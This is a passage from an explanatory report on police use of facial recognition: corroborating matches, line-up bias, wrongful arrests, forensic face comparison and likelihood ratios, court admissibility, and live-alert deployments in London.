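A force could instead give the second reviewer the whole list without saying which face the first chose, and pass on a lead only if both chose the same face. In the 1,000 searches above, this would reduce the correct leads from 192 to about 92, assuming both reviewers were as accurate as the passport staff and judged independently.

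A second reviewer's effect on wrong leads would depend on whether both reviewers picked the same wrong faces. If each reviewer's wrong picks fell at random among the faces on the list, the two would agree on an innocent person only about 24 times, and innocent people would make up about a fifth of the leads. If their wrong picks always fell on the same lookalike, they would agree on an innocent person about 189 times, and the share of innocent people would stay at 67%. Real lists probably fall somewhere in between. A second reviewer who is better at rejecting lookalikes, such as an examiner, is more useful than just another colleague.

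### Handing over a lead

The user's message to the investigator should say that the software suggested this person and that a reviewer thought the faces might match. It should also describe the image quality, any features that didn't seem to fit and anything the reviewer couldn't see. An investigator who receives only a name and a custody photograph can't tell a strong lead from a weak one.

The Home Office's factsheet refers to a match that the operator has "confirmed", which suggests that the identity is settled. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the Police National Database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, was more careful when she told LBC that the technology "provides investigative leads, not evidence" and that investigators must carry out further checks before they act.

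In a 2026 Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, roughly a third wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification or were unsure whether it does, according to Biometric Update. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year. The respondents were only 13% of eligible users and may not be typical. Investigators who only receive the results may know less, because most of the existing guidance and training was written for users of the system.

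In March and April 2026, the inspectorate visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency, which tackles serious and organised crime. It reported in November that experienced investigators generally understood the need to corroborate a match. Less experienced ones often had a weaker understanding, and some didn't know that a search result was intelligence, which requires further enquiries before enforcement action. LBC reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers' heavy reliance on the technology "led to inappropriate investigative action".

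That small number is hard to interpret, because there may be no record of a wrong lead if the file doesn't mention the search. Police leaders and campaigners agree on the rule, but the inspection found that officers don't always follow it. The inspectorate wants the College of Policing to include guidance on facial recognition in the national training for investigators, and every force to have a policy by mid-2027.

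### What counts as corroboration

Corroboration is evidence that links the person to the offence without relying on the facial recognition result. Evidence can meet this test even if police looked for it only because of the search. Phone records that place a suspect at the scene, for example, would mean the same if an informant had supplied the name. A colleague's opinion that the faces match is not corroboration, because it depends on the same two pictures.

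Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury after relying on a visual check instead of corroboration. Software had matched him to footage of a burglary, and a person then compared the pictures by eye and accepted the match. This check could not correct for his likeness to the burglar, because the reviewer compared only their appearance. Police held him for nine hours, according to Big Brother Watch.

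Police should have questioned the match further because Choudhury is from Southampton, outside the Thames Valley force's area. A detective who asks local colleagues for a name will usually hear about local people, but a national database can return a lookalike from anywhere in the country. The larger the area a search covers, the more important it is to find evidence connecting the person with the scene of the crime.

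| What the investigator has | Does it corroborate the match? |
|---|---|
| Another officer thinks the faces match | No. The officer is judging the same pictures. |
| The similarity score is high | No. The score measures the same likeness. |
| The person has a police record | Hardly. The search only covered people whom the police had already photographed. |
| The person lives near the scene | A little after a national search, and less if the database held only local people. |
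| Height, build and age fit | A little. A clear mismatch is a strong reason to stop. |
| Phone, travel or payment records place the person at the scene | Yes, if the times fit and the person was using the phone or card. |
| Fingerprints or DNA come from the scene | Yes, unless the person had an innocent reason to be there. |
| The person has the stolen goods | Yes, though they may have bought them from the thief. |

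Investigators should look for evidence against the match as hard as they look for evidence in favour. In the Trevis Williams case, any officer who compared the victim's description of the offender with Williams's record before the arrest could have seen that his height didn't fit.

### Why a line-up is not independent

An investigator with a possible suspect may show the witness a photo line-up, in which a picture of the suspect appears among pictures of people who are not under suspicion, often called fillers. If the suspect was found through a facial recognition search, the witness's choice of that person is much weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, even though it seems to be fresh evidence from someone who was there.

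Facial recognition software searches a large number of faces for the one most like the offender's. If it finds the wrong person and police put that person in a line-up, the suspect probably looks more like the offender than any of the fillers do, since police usually choose fillers to fit a general description. A witness may then pick the innocent suspect because they remember the offender well. The software and the witness are responding to the same likeness, so the witness's choice does not independently corroborate the match.

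Suppose other evidence, such as a car's number plate, leads police to a suspect, and a witness picks that suspect 60% of the time if guilty and 5% of the time if innocent. A pick is then 12 times as likely if the suspect is guilty. Now suppose a face search leads police to the suspect instead. The witness still picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time, but picks an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. A pick is then only 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty.

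The odds of guilt after a line-up are the earlier odds multiplied by that ratio. If one lead in three names the right person, the odds before the line-up are 1 to 2, or 0.5. An ordinary line-up raises them to 6, a probability of 86%. A line-up built around a search result raises them only from 0.5 to 0.75, a probability of 43%, so the suspect is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. An investigator who treated this line-up as an ordinary one would overestimate the probability of guilt by a factor of two.

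The wrongful arrest of Jalil Richardson in a Jacksonville case followed this route from a search result to a line-up. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over a theft from a watch shop after a search returned his old driving licence photograph. The security contractor who picked him from a photo line-up had seen the theft only on CCTV. She was comparing a stranger's face with the same footage used for the search, so her choice added even less evidence than an eyewitness's would have.

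Choosing fillers who look more like the suspect would help a little, because an innocent suspect would stand out less. It would also help if the officer running the line-up didn't know who the suspect was and so couldn't reveal it to the witness. But even with both measures, the software would still have selected the suspect for looking like the offender. It is safer to find independent evidence first and treat the line-up as a minor addition to it.

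### Deciding whether to arrest

In England and Wales, an officer arresting someone without a warrant needs reasonable grounds to suspect them of an offence and to believe that the arrest is necessary. A search result can be a reason to investigate someone, but it does not establish whether officers need to detain them now or could invite them to a voluntary interview.

The strongest argument for an early arrest is that it can produce corroborating evidence. After an arrest, officers may be able to search the person's home, seize their phone and take their fingerprints. If they wait, a guilty suspect may destroy evidence or attack someone else. But if the match is wrong, the wrong person is arrested and may be searched, and in the example above most leads would be wrong. Officers can often check records, other cameras and the person's likely whereabouts before making an arrest. An immediate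 arrest is easier to justify when there is immediate danger and the image is good.

The searches can also save police time. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around 14 days without the technology and typically minutes with it. The force also used it to help find Craig Walters, who attacked a woman after following her off a bus. Officers arrested him within 48 hours, and he received a life sentence in 2021. HMICFRS adds that searches have reduced the need for routine media appeals, which show a suspect's picture to the public.

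These are real benefits, and a late identification may leave a dangerous man free. But the 14-day comparison measures how quickly police get a name, not how often the name is right, and the Home Office chose its examples from successful cases. Biometric Update reports that the 2026 inspection found forces generally couldn't show clear improvements in performance from searching more, which an earlier inspectorate report had urged them to do. The time saved is also a reason to corroborate, because if a search replaces two weeks of work, an investigator can spend a day checking the result and still be far ahead.

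### How many wrongful arrests are known

In April 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group whose lawyers represented Robert Williams, knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States that followed an incorrect facial recognition result. Others have come to light since, including those of Christopher Gatlin and Trevis Williams. In Britain, Big Brother Watch cites the cases of Choudhury and a roofer from Harlesden, London, whom the authorities took to court.

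The ACLU's figure counts known cases and doesn't estimate the total. A case becomes known only if someone discovers that police used the software and makes that public. A person whom police release after a few hours may never learn why officers came to the door, and a defendant who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence won't appear in the count either. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of arrests that followed a search. The known cases do show that these errors have led to the arrest of innocent people despite a human check.

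### Detroit's rules and the fall in searches

Williams sued Detroit, and the June 2024 settlement bars the city's police from arresting someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a result followed directly by a photo line-up. Before putting someone identified by facial recognition in a line-up, police need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

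Detroit police ran 100 searches in 2023 and nine in 2025. Supporters of the rules can read this drop as a success. If detectives stopped searching because they could no longer go straight from a result to a line-up and an arrest, they probably had little other evidence in many of the earlier searches. On this reading, the rules prevented the searches most likely to harm an innocent person.

The fall could instead mean that the rules, or the fear of another lawsuit, have made detectives give up a useful tool. The settlement limits what police may do with a result, but they can still search and then look for other evidence. A fall of 91% suggests that some have stopped doing so. Detroit already restricted searches to serious crimes such as violent offences and home invasions, so a lost lead could mean that a violent offender stays free. Crime in the city also fell over these years, but not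 nearly enough to explain the change.

The number of searches can't show which reading is right, because it would fall under both. Detroit could learn more by checking how many leads in the 2023 cases named the right person, and how many of those correct leads detectives could have corroborated under the new rules. If detectives could have corroborated most of them, the rules themselves prevent few convictions, and the city could encourage detectives to search more often without relaxing the rules.

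## Comparing faces as evidence for a court

Investigators can drop a lead from a face comparison when other evidence contradicts it. But if prosecutors use the resemblance as evidence in court, the person who compared the faces has to explain how they reached their opinion and how often such opinions are wrong.

The *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) from OSAC, which drafts forensic science standards in the United States, distinguishes three levels of work. An assessment is a quick comparison, for example at a border checkpoint, and often leaves no record. A review is more thorough and often produces a lead. An examination, the usual level for court, is the most rigorous and needs the most detailed records. The basic method is the same at all three levels, but an examiner should have a colleague check the result.

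### The examiner's procedure

Practitioners wrote most of the guidance. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), whose members mostly compare faces for US agencies, publishes guidelines and a list of facial features to examine. SWGDE's *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison*, from a similar group for digital evidence, refers readers to FISWG for the details. OSAC divides facial comparison into four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V).

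In the analysis, the examiner decides whether the questioned image, which shows the offender, is detailed enough to compare. Low resolution, poor light or an awkward angle may end the examination. If the image is usable, the examiner should write down the visible features before looking at the known image, which shows the suspect. This order guards against circular reasoning, though OSAC's guide doesn't prescribe it. An examiner who has just seen a mole in a clear custody photograph may take a dark smudge on the CCTV frame for the same mole.

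The examiner then compares the faces feature by feature, noting the shape, position and proportions of parts such as the nostrils and ear lobes, along with any scars or marks. OSAC advises against labels such as "round face" or "Roman nose" because examiners apply them inconsistently. Examiners may overlay the images only as an aid, and only if both show the face from the same viewpoint. OSAC rules out measuring distances and angles on the face because the measurements change with the lens, the pose and the distance from the camera.

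Evaluation means deciding how much weight to give the similarities and differences. Many people have a straight nose, so sharing one is weak evidence that two images show the same person. A different hairline may only mean that the photographs were taken years apart, but a clearly different ear shape, well lit in both images, could rule the suspect out.

OSAC recommends that a second examiner verify the first examiner's result. Its definition of verification covers both a review of the first examiner's opinion and an independent analysis, but only the independent analysis gives the court a second opinion. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, people were more willing to declare a match after seeing the label "same person" than after seeing "different people", even when they thought the label came from another person. The second examiner should therefore start from the original images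 without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations* describes a centre where a full comparison follows a double-blind procedure and takes half a day.

OSAC recommends feature comparison based on practitioners' collective experience, and cites research that found it accurate when one of the two images was taken in controlled conditions. However, Edmond, White and colleagues (2021) write in *Facial Recognition and Image Comparison Evidence* that almost none of FISWG's documents has a scientific basis. Short courses that teach the method have improved accuracy little or not at all. An examiner who follows the procedure leaves a record that others can check, but still needs test results to show that they can match faces. In 2026, OSAC was still drafting guides to using ACE-V and to the image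 factors that affect a comparison.

### What to withhold from the examiner

An examiner doesn't need to know what the crime was, whom the detectives suspect, whether the suspect has a criminal record or what other evidence exists. Edmond and colleagues list disclosing these details among the common ways investigators bias a comparison. If the suspect came from a facial recognition search, the agency should also withhold the similarity score, the suspect's rank on the candidate list and the reviewer's verdict.

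Withholding this information protects the examiner's accuracy and keeps the court from counting evidence twice. Suppose police find a suspect's fingerprint at the scene, and an examiner who knows this decides that a blurred face is probably the suspect's. The jury hears two pieces of evidence, but the second partly repeats the first. In *R v Tang*, an Australian robbery case, the anatomist who compared the images seems to have known about the other evidence, including a fingerprint on stolen goods.

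To compare the photographs, the examiner needs to know when each was taken, what camera was used, if known, and whether anyone has edited it. Edmond and colleagues recommend "sequential unmasking", in which the examiner receives further information in stages and records a provisional result before each one. Someone else has to hold the case file and decide what to pass on. That person could also supply photographs of several similar-looking people without saying which is the suspect, because giving an examiner only one face to compare is a strong hint.

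Examiners should list in their report what they knew and when they learned it. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Documentation* also calls for the report to include the images, any database searched, the method, the opinion and the scale used to express it.

### Stating an opinion on a scale

SWGDE says that a facial comparison cannot provide a positive identification, and that examiners should instead use a standard scale to state how strongly their observations support an opinion. The Danish centre's scale runs from −3 to +3, with 0 for an inconclusive result. OSAC prefers the word "opinion" to "conclusion", though this wording does not make the judgement more accurate.

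A scale ranks opinions but doesn't show how often each one is wrong. Jurors in *Tang* asked how accurate the anatomist's technique was, what percentage of its matches were correct and how many matching features she needed to decide that two photographs showed the same person. According to Edmond and colleagues, they didn't get adequate answers. A 2007 FBI training outline, *Forensic Photographic Comparisons*, said that statistics could sometimes support an examiner's evaluation but were not required.

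A laboratory can calculate a likelihood ratio for each score on its scale by testing its examiners on pairs of images with known answers. If the examiners gave +2 to 30% of same-person pairs and 1% of different-person pairs, the likelihood ratio for +2 would be 30, meaning that the score is 30 times as likely when the images show the same person as when they show different people.

### What a likelihood ratio means

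A likelihood ratio compares how probable the findings are under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = probability of the findings if the images show the same person / probability of the findings if they show different people

The ratio measures the strength of the comparison, not the probability that the suspect is the offender. That also depends on the other evidence, which sets the prior odds:

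odds after the comparison = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose an examiner's findings have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and the offender could be any one of 100,000 people, with nothing else to single out the suspect. The prior odds are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of about 0.01, or a probability of about 1% that the suspect is the offender. The probability is low even with a ratio this high because about 100 innocent people in a population of that size would resemble the offender just as closely.

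Combined with other evidence, the same comparison can make a very strong case. If a partial number plate had narrowed the suspects to ten equally likely people, the prior odds would be 1 to 9. The comparison would raise them to about 111 to 1, a probability of 99%.

A witness who testifies that "there is only a one in 1,000 chance that this is someone else" has confused the probability that someone else would match this well with the probability that the person in the image is someone else. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. An examiner can avoid it by giving only the strength of the comparison and leaving the prior odds to the court, which hears the rest of the evidence.

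### When a search found the suspect

The 1% example applies to someone whom police found only by searching for lookalikes. If the police hold photographs of all 100,000 people, software can find some of the 100 or so innocent people who closely resemble the offender. A good algorithm does better than picking at random among the lookalikes, so the real probability may be much higher than 1%, but only tests of the search on similar images can show how much higher.

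Another risk is counting the same likeness twice. Suppose a force has tested its searches and knows that one lead in three names the right person, which makes the odds 1 to 2. An examiner then compares the faces and reports a ratio of 1,000. Multiplying the two gives odds of 500 to 1, a probability of 99.8%, but the search had already used the likeness to produce the lead.

This calculation is wrong if the ratio of 1,000 came from comparing ordinary strangers, because the software selected this suspect for looking like the offender. If one wrong lead in five resembled the offender as closely as a true match does, the correct ratio would be 5. The odds would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, a probability of 71%, which is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

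The examiner can compare the features without knowing how police found the suspect, but whoever calculates the likelihood ratio has to know. If a facial recognition search found the suspect, the laboratory should calculate the ratio using pairs of lookalikes selected by similar software.

### Who may give evidence

Edmond and colleagues argue that courts should admit an opinion about identity only from someone who can identify the face better than the jury. The table gives their position on five possible sources of such opinions.

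| Source | Possible advantage | What Edmond and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator who has studied the footage | Repeated exposure to the images | Exclude the opinion, because repeated viewing adds little accuracy and the investigator knows the rest of the case |
| Someone who knew the suspect before the investigation | Has seen the face in many settings over time | Admit, without requiring a test of the individual |
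| Facial examiner | Skill at comparing strangers' faces | Admit if the images are reasonably good, with the examiner's own test results |
| Super-recogniser | Natural ability | Admit with test results, which a researcher who studies such people should explain |
| Algorithm | Accuracy that testers can measure | Admit only after tests in similar conditions, with a specialist to explain the result |

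Investigators differ from people who already knew the suspect in how they learned the face. When researchers asked people to match photographs to CCTV images, accuracy was about 90% for faces they knew personally and 70% for strangers. A detective who replays footage of one robbery a hundred times learns those images without learning how the suspect looks on other days. Familiarity also fades, so a court should ask when the witness last saw the suspect.

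Super-recognisers are harder to fit into court procedure. Many can't explain how they know two faces match, and some may give an explanation that had nothing to do with their decision. Cross-examining them about their reasons may therefore reveal little, but a researcher can tell the court how often they were right on a relevant test. OSAC doesn't accept comparing the face as a whole as a forensic method, so super-recognisers who work quickly by general impression fall outside its guidance, even if they score highly on tests.

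### How Australian and English courts have decided

Australian courts have often excluded weak opinions without asking whether the witness could match faces. In *Smith v The Queen* (2001), two police officers who had met the defendant identified him in images of a bank robbery. The High Court, Australia's highest court, excluded their evidence because the jurors would spend more time looking at him during the trial than the officers had spent with him.

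Prosecutors turned to anatomists to compare faces. In *Tang*, in 2006, a New South Wales appeal court let an anatomist describe similarities between two faces but not say that they belonged to the same person. This compromise left the jury to guess how strongly a squarish chin and a dimple supported a match, without knowing how common those features were or whether they tended to occur together.

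In *Honeysett v The Queen* (2014), an anatomy professor testified that a well-disguised armed robber and the defendant shared the same build, posture, skull shape and skin colour, among other features. The High Court unanimously held this evidence inadmissible. The Evidence Act requires an expert's opinion to be based wholly or substantially on "specialised knowledge", and the court found that the professor had relied on his subjective impression of the images instead of his knowledge of anatomy.

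Edmond and colleagues agree with the result in *Honeysett* but criticise the reasoning, because everyone who compares faces relies on a subjective impression. On that reasoning, a judge could exclude a facial examiner with excellent test results. The judges never asked whether the professor could compare disguised people more accurately than a juror. Australian courts have also let investigators act as lay witnesses, who need no specialised knowledge, and identify voices on recordings. Courts could use the same argument to admit opinions about faces that they would exclude from an expert under *Honeysett*.

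English courts have been more permissive. In *R v Atkins*, the prosecution's expert, a medical artist, compared the defendant with a single poor frame taken at night. The Court of Appeal held in 2009 that such an expert may use graded phrases to say how strongly the findings support a match, even without a database showing how common the features are. The jury must understand that the phrases express the expert's judgement and not a statistic. Graded phrases are more informative than a bare list of similarities, but they give jurors a measure of strength that nobody has tested. Later changes to the Criminal Procedure Rules may have tightened the English approach, according to Edmond and colleagues.

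Excluding an expert may leave the jury to compare the faces unaided. At Tang's retrial, prosecutors did not call the anatomist, and the jury still convicted him. Jurors are usually no better than other members of the public at matching strangers, and they see the defendant in the dock. Edmond and colleagues therefore propose sometimes barring jurors from using a poor image to identify anyone, while letting them see it for other purposes, such as deciding whether the robber carried a gun.

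This rule could lead to the acquittal of a guilty defendant if the footage is the main evidence, but it is sound for images on which tested examiners also fail. When the image is good, it is better to find a competent examiner.

### Disclosing the search

Prosecutors may rely on a witness in court and never mention the facial recognition search that led police to the defendant. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey detectives investigating a robbery sent CCTV footage to the New York police. A detective there took a still from the footage, and a facial recognition search using that still returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of sets of photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the search, including the software's error rates, the other candidates and any changes to the image.

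A New Jersey appeal court ordered the disclosure of details of a facial recognition search after the trial judge had refused. The search had shaped the investigation, so its reliability was relevant even though the state's case at trial would rest on other evidence. With the full candidate list, the defence can show how many other people resembled the offender and ask why police didn't investigate them. The search details may also show that an analyst edited the image or tried several versions before finding a match.

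The decision binds only lower courts in New Jersey, but any police force can prepare for similar requests by keeping these records. Police can't easily reconstruct a candidate list later, because the database and the software change.

### Reporting an algorithm's score

In their 2021 evidence to Parliament, White and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, algorithms' one-to-one face comparisons had not been presented in court. They called this incongruous because scientists had studied that task especially closely in both software and human experts. The same software also gives the same pair of images the same score every time, and a laboratory can test it on thousands of pairs. Combining an examiner's rating with an independent algorithm score can be more accurate than using either alone.

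The raw score would mean little to a jury, so a laboratory would have to convert it into a likelihood ratio. Suppose that scores close to the one in the case occur in 20% of same-person pairs and 0.02% of different-person pairs. The ratio is 20 divided by 0.02, or 1,000. The smaller percentage is hard to estimate because such scores are rare among different-person pairs. The laboratory would need 50,000 of these pairs to expect ten such scores. About 225 people, each filmed once by CCTV and photographed once in custody conditions, would supply that many pairs, although each face would appear in hundreds of them.

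Such a test is feasible, but a laboratory would have to repeat it for different kinds of image and groups of people. A ratio measured on clear portraits could badly overstate the evidence from a dark frame. Sometimes the software would give no score because it could not detect a face. Noyes and Moreton cite a 2018 evaluation in which algorithms that police used in the field failed to detect a face in 55% to 60% of images. Algorithms have improved since, so before relying on this figure, a laboratory should test current software on images like the one in the case.

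An algorithm's score is also hard to explain under cross-examination. The patterns the algorithm uses don't correspond neatly to the nose, eyes or mouth, so a facial examiner can't explain a high score by pointing to a matching ear. Edmond and colleagues propose that courts hear from "meta-experts", who understand how the system works and how often it fails. Australian courts already hear such witnesses on software that interprets complex DNA samples. Edmond and colleagues would keep the score out of court if a company's claim to commercial secrecy prevents the defence from testing it.

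Rules on machine-generated evidence only partly address these problems. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published for public comment a draft Rule 707, which would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The draft has not taken effect and would not directly govern state courts. English courts have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice began reconsidering that presumption in 2025, after the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software helped to convict innocent people. The presumption is also poorly suited to facial recognition, because software that is working properly can still give a high similarity score to images of two different people.

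A court should admit a facial recognition score only if the laboratory has validated the software on comparable images, reports the result as a likelihood ratio and gives the defence what it needs to challenge the validation tests. The examiner should reach an opinion before seeing the score. If the same algorithm found the suspect, prosecutors should not present its high score as confirmation, because that score is the reason the suspect is in court.

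## Responding to live alerts and mobile checks

A facial examiner may spend half a day on one comparison for a court. An officer who receives a live alert has a few seconds before the person walks past, and an officer making a mobile check may have nobody to consult. In both of these cases the person is present, so the officer can find out who the person is instead of relying on the likeness. But while doing so, the officer may treat an innocent person as a suspect.

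### Before the cameras go on

In the High Court case *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe in detail how a live deployment should run under the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024. An officer must first apply in writing to an authorising officer and attach assessments of the effects on the local community, equality and data protection. The policy allows three uses: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests a particular person will be. The authorising officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would work, or if the expected benefit doesn't justify the effect on the public's rights.

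The watchlist has to suit the purpose. For a crime hotspot, it can include people who are wanted by the courts, suspected of serious crimes, or under court orders they could be arrested for breaking. Other deployments can search for missing people or victims of serious crime. The lists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025. Officers in the street need to know why a person is on the list, because a missing person may need help and someone under a court order may be obeying it.

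A "gold" commander is responsible for the deployment's overall strategy, and a "silver" commander runs it on the ground and can suspend or end it at any time. "Bronze" commanders handle particular parts of the operation.

### The seconds after an alert

The system blurs any face that doesn't reach the threshold on the officers' screens and deletes its biometric data. If a face reaches the threshold, officers compare the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decide whether the match is credible. Under the London policy, the "engagement officers" who deal with the public make this decision, while a trained operator monitors the video. The engagement officers should consider whether the lighting, the equipment or something about the person's appearance could have caused the alert. They must not approach someone automatically because of an alert, but they are generally expected to approach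 unless their comparison or a safety risk gives them a reason not to.

The time officers have to assess an alert depends on where they stand. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe deployments in Stratford, east London, where officers stood under the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a matched person reached them within a few seconds. At a normal walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, moving the officers ten metres further away would add about seven seconds, but it would also make the person easier to lose. Fussey and Murray would accept that risk because they put the rights of the public above operational convenience.

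In those trials, staff in a control room, usually a van, compared the images and radioed a description to officers in the street. Some officers also had handheld devices that could show the images. The radios and devices often failed. On the coldest day of the winter, officers had to look for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood. In Leicester Square before Christmas, they had to find a blond man in his twenties whose clothes were outside the camera's view.

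A useful message to officers includes both images, the person's clothing and direction, the reason for the listing, and whether to watch the person or stop them. In the London trials, staff sometimes radioed a description while they were still comparing the faces, to gain time. Every time they did this, officers tried to stop the person, even when the staff later decided that the match wasn't credible.

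### What officers can do before they know who it is

Police in England and Wales can ask anyone to stop and give their name, but the person generally has no duty to answer or stay unless the officer uses a specific legal power. An arrest without a warrant requires reasonable grounds for suspicion. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer can take fingerprints in the street without consent only from someone reasonably suspected of an offence, and only if the officer can't readily establish the person's name or has reason to doubt it.

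An alert may contribute to reasonable suspicion, but under the London policy officers should not treat it as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. They should make further enquiries first. If someone won't cooperate and an officer honestly believes immediate arrest or detention is necessary, the officer can act but must then check the person's identity as soon as practicable.

Those enquiries usually begin with a request for a name or an identity document. Officers may then scan the person's fingerprints or consult police records. In the London trials of 2018 and 2019, officers used a scripted request for a name so that they could check the alert, but they could arrest someone who refused fingerprinting and take them to a police station. A person who hears that threat can't easily tell that the first question was voluntary. Refusing to answer is also poor evidence of being the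 wanted person, because an innocent person may object to the stop.

### Forty-two alerts in London

Fussey and Murray observed the last six of the Metropolitan Police's ten live facial recognition trials, from June 2018 to February 2019. They recorded what staff decided about each alert and what officers found when they checked the person's identity, so their report is a rare measure of human judgement in the field.

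The system raised 46 alerts. The researchers left out three that came before the street teams were in place and one for a man whom officers had already stopped that day. The table shows what happened after the other 42.

| Deployment | Alerts | Judged not credible | Lost in the crowd | Stopped | Right person | Wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, first | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
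| Stratford, second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 22 | 8 | 14 |

Police judged 26 of the 42 alerts credible and tried to stop all 26 people. They lost four in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Eight of those were the right person and 14, almost two-thirds, were the wrong person, even though police had judged each match credible.

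Murray told the New Statesman that the system was wrong 81% of the time. That figure treats all 34 unconfirmed alerts as errors, including the 16 that staff rejected and the four for people who got away. Most of the rejected alerts were probably wrong, and some plainly were, such as two that matched people of different sexes, but nobody checked the identities of the people stopped by the system's alerts in those 16 cases. The magazine also reports that four of the eight correctly matched people were never caught, but in the 2019 report, the four who got away are separate from the eight.

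Staff accepted the first seven alerts, although only one was right. Briefings may have encouraged this. Officers heard that an alert was never enough to establish identity, but one briefing also described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Staff first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment and rejected alerts more often afterwards.

Police sometimes judged correct matches to be wrong. In Soho, one officer was deciding that two images showed different men because their ages seemed to differ, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the man, who was wanted. In Romford, street officers stopped a person whose match the control room had rejected, and the match was correct.

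The watchlist could also be out of date even when a match was correct. One of the eight people was no longer wanted. Another told officers that the courts had already dealt with the listed offence, and officers arrested him for a lesser one.

The alerts' similarity scores suggest that many of the wrongful stops resulted from the trials' low threshold of 0.55. In the four deployments for which the report lists scores, a threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrongful stops and kept six of the eight correct alerts. The Metropolitan Police have used 0.64 since July 2024. That threshold would have kept only three of the eight correct alerts, although newer software may score the same faces differently.

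### How an alert creates suspicion

Officers have traditionally formed suspicions from what they saw or from recognising someone. In live facial recognition, the software makes the first identification. Drawing on the London trials and similar ones in South Wales, Fussey, Davies and Innes argue in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* that the officer becomes an intermediary who interprets and acts on the computer's suggestion. The alert gives officers a reason to look for signs of guilt before they have seen the person do anything.

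The researchers describe this as a new form of "bureaucratic suspicion", which rests on police records about a person instead of evidence from a particular crime. Officers still have a lot of discretion. They choose who goes on the watchlist and where the cameras stand, and they can ignore an alert, so the researchers prefer "assisted" to "automated" facial recognition. But the software's settings affect how officers use their discretion, because their willingness to intervene rises and falls with the number of alerts.

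Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials* reports that officers in the study tended to agree with the algorithm, especially when the score was high. But it also reports that the researchers saw officers discount alerts after a false positive.

Officers also treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious. Police made eight arrests at the first Romford trial, but only two followed alerts from the cameras. Three more followed stops of people who ran down a side street after passing the information boards or who avoided the police van, and another followed a stop of someone who covered their face. One man was fined £90 after a confrontation that began when he covered his face. These stops took so many officers away that the trial ended early. Some of the people who avoided the cameras were committing offences, and one was wanted for a serious crime. But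 the Metropolitan Police had presented the exercise as a trial, so avoiding the cameras was also a way to decline to take part.

### Fewer false alerts

False alerts have become much rarer since 2019. Holgate and Farbey record that 2.1% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false from January to 10 September 2024. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false. The force recorded 12 false alerts from January to 10 October 2025.

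In 2024–25, the most recent year with annual figures, ten of the force's 2,077 alerts were false. According to POST, the true alerts led to 962 arrests, so more than half did not end in an arrest. Those stops weren't necessarily mistakes, because the watchlist includes people whom police want to check on or help. The force told Statewatch that its next annual report would appear around October 2026 (*England*, 2026).

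That report should include the results of a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, which began in October 2025. Police fixed cameras to lampposts instead of vans and monitored them remotely, while officers in the street made the stops. The force says the system scanned almost half a million people and raised one false alert. Statewatch notes that the force has not released the full evaluation, so nobody outside the force can check how it determined that the other alerts were correct.

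The force's plan for fixed cameras across the West End would extend this arrangement. Remote monitoring could help keep the two jobs separate, since an operator several miles away can't rush out to stop someone before a colleague has finished comparing the faces. But that operator can reach the officers only by radio or phone, and these communications failed during the Soho and Romford trials.

### When almost every alert is right

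An officer who sees only correct alerts for months has good reason to trust the next one. At the 2024–25 rate, about one alert in 208 was false. Watchlist data in the High Court case imply about nine identifications per deployment, so an officer who attended every deployment would see a false alert about once in 22 deployments. The field evidence doesn't settle whether this record makes officers less likely to notice a false alert.

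The best available comparison is between the 2018 and 2019 trials and the 2025 figures. If all 16 alerts that staff rejected in the trials were wrong, staff caught 16 of 30 false alerts, or about half. In 2025, officers made no approach after four of the 12 false alerts, or a third. Growing trust would produce such a drop, but with only 12 cases the difference could easily be chance. Officers may also have failed to find some of the four people instead of rejecting the match. The higher threshold also leaves officers with closer lookalikes, which are harder to reject.

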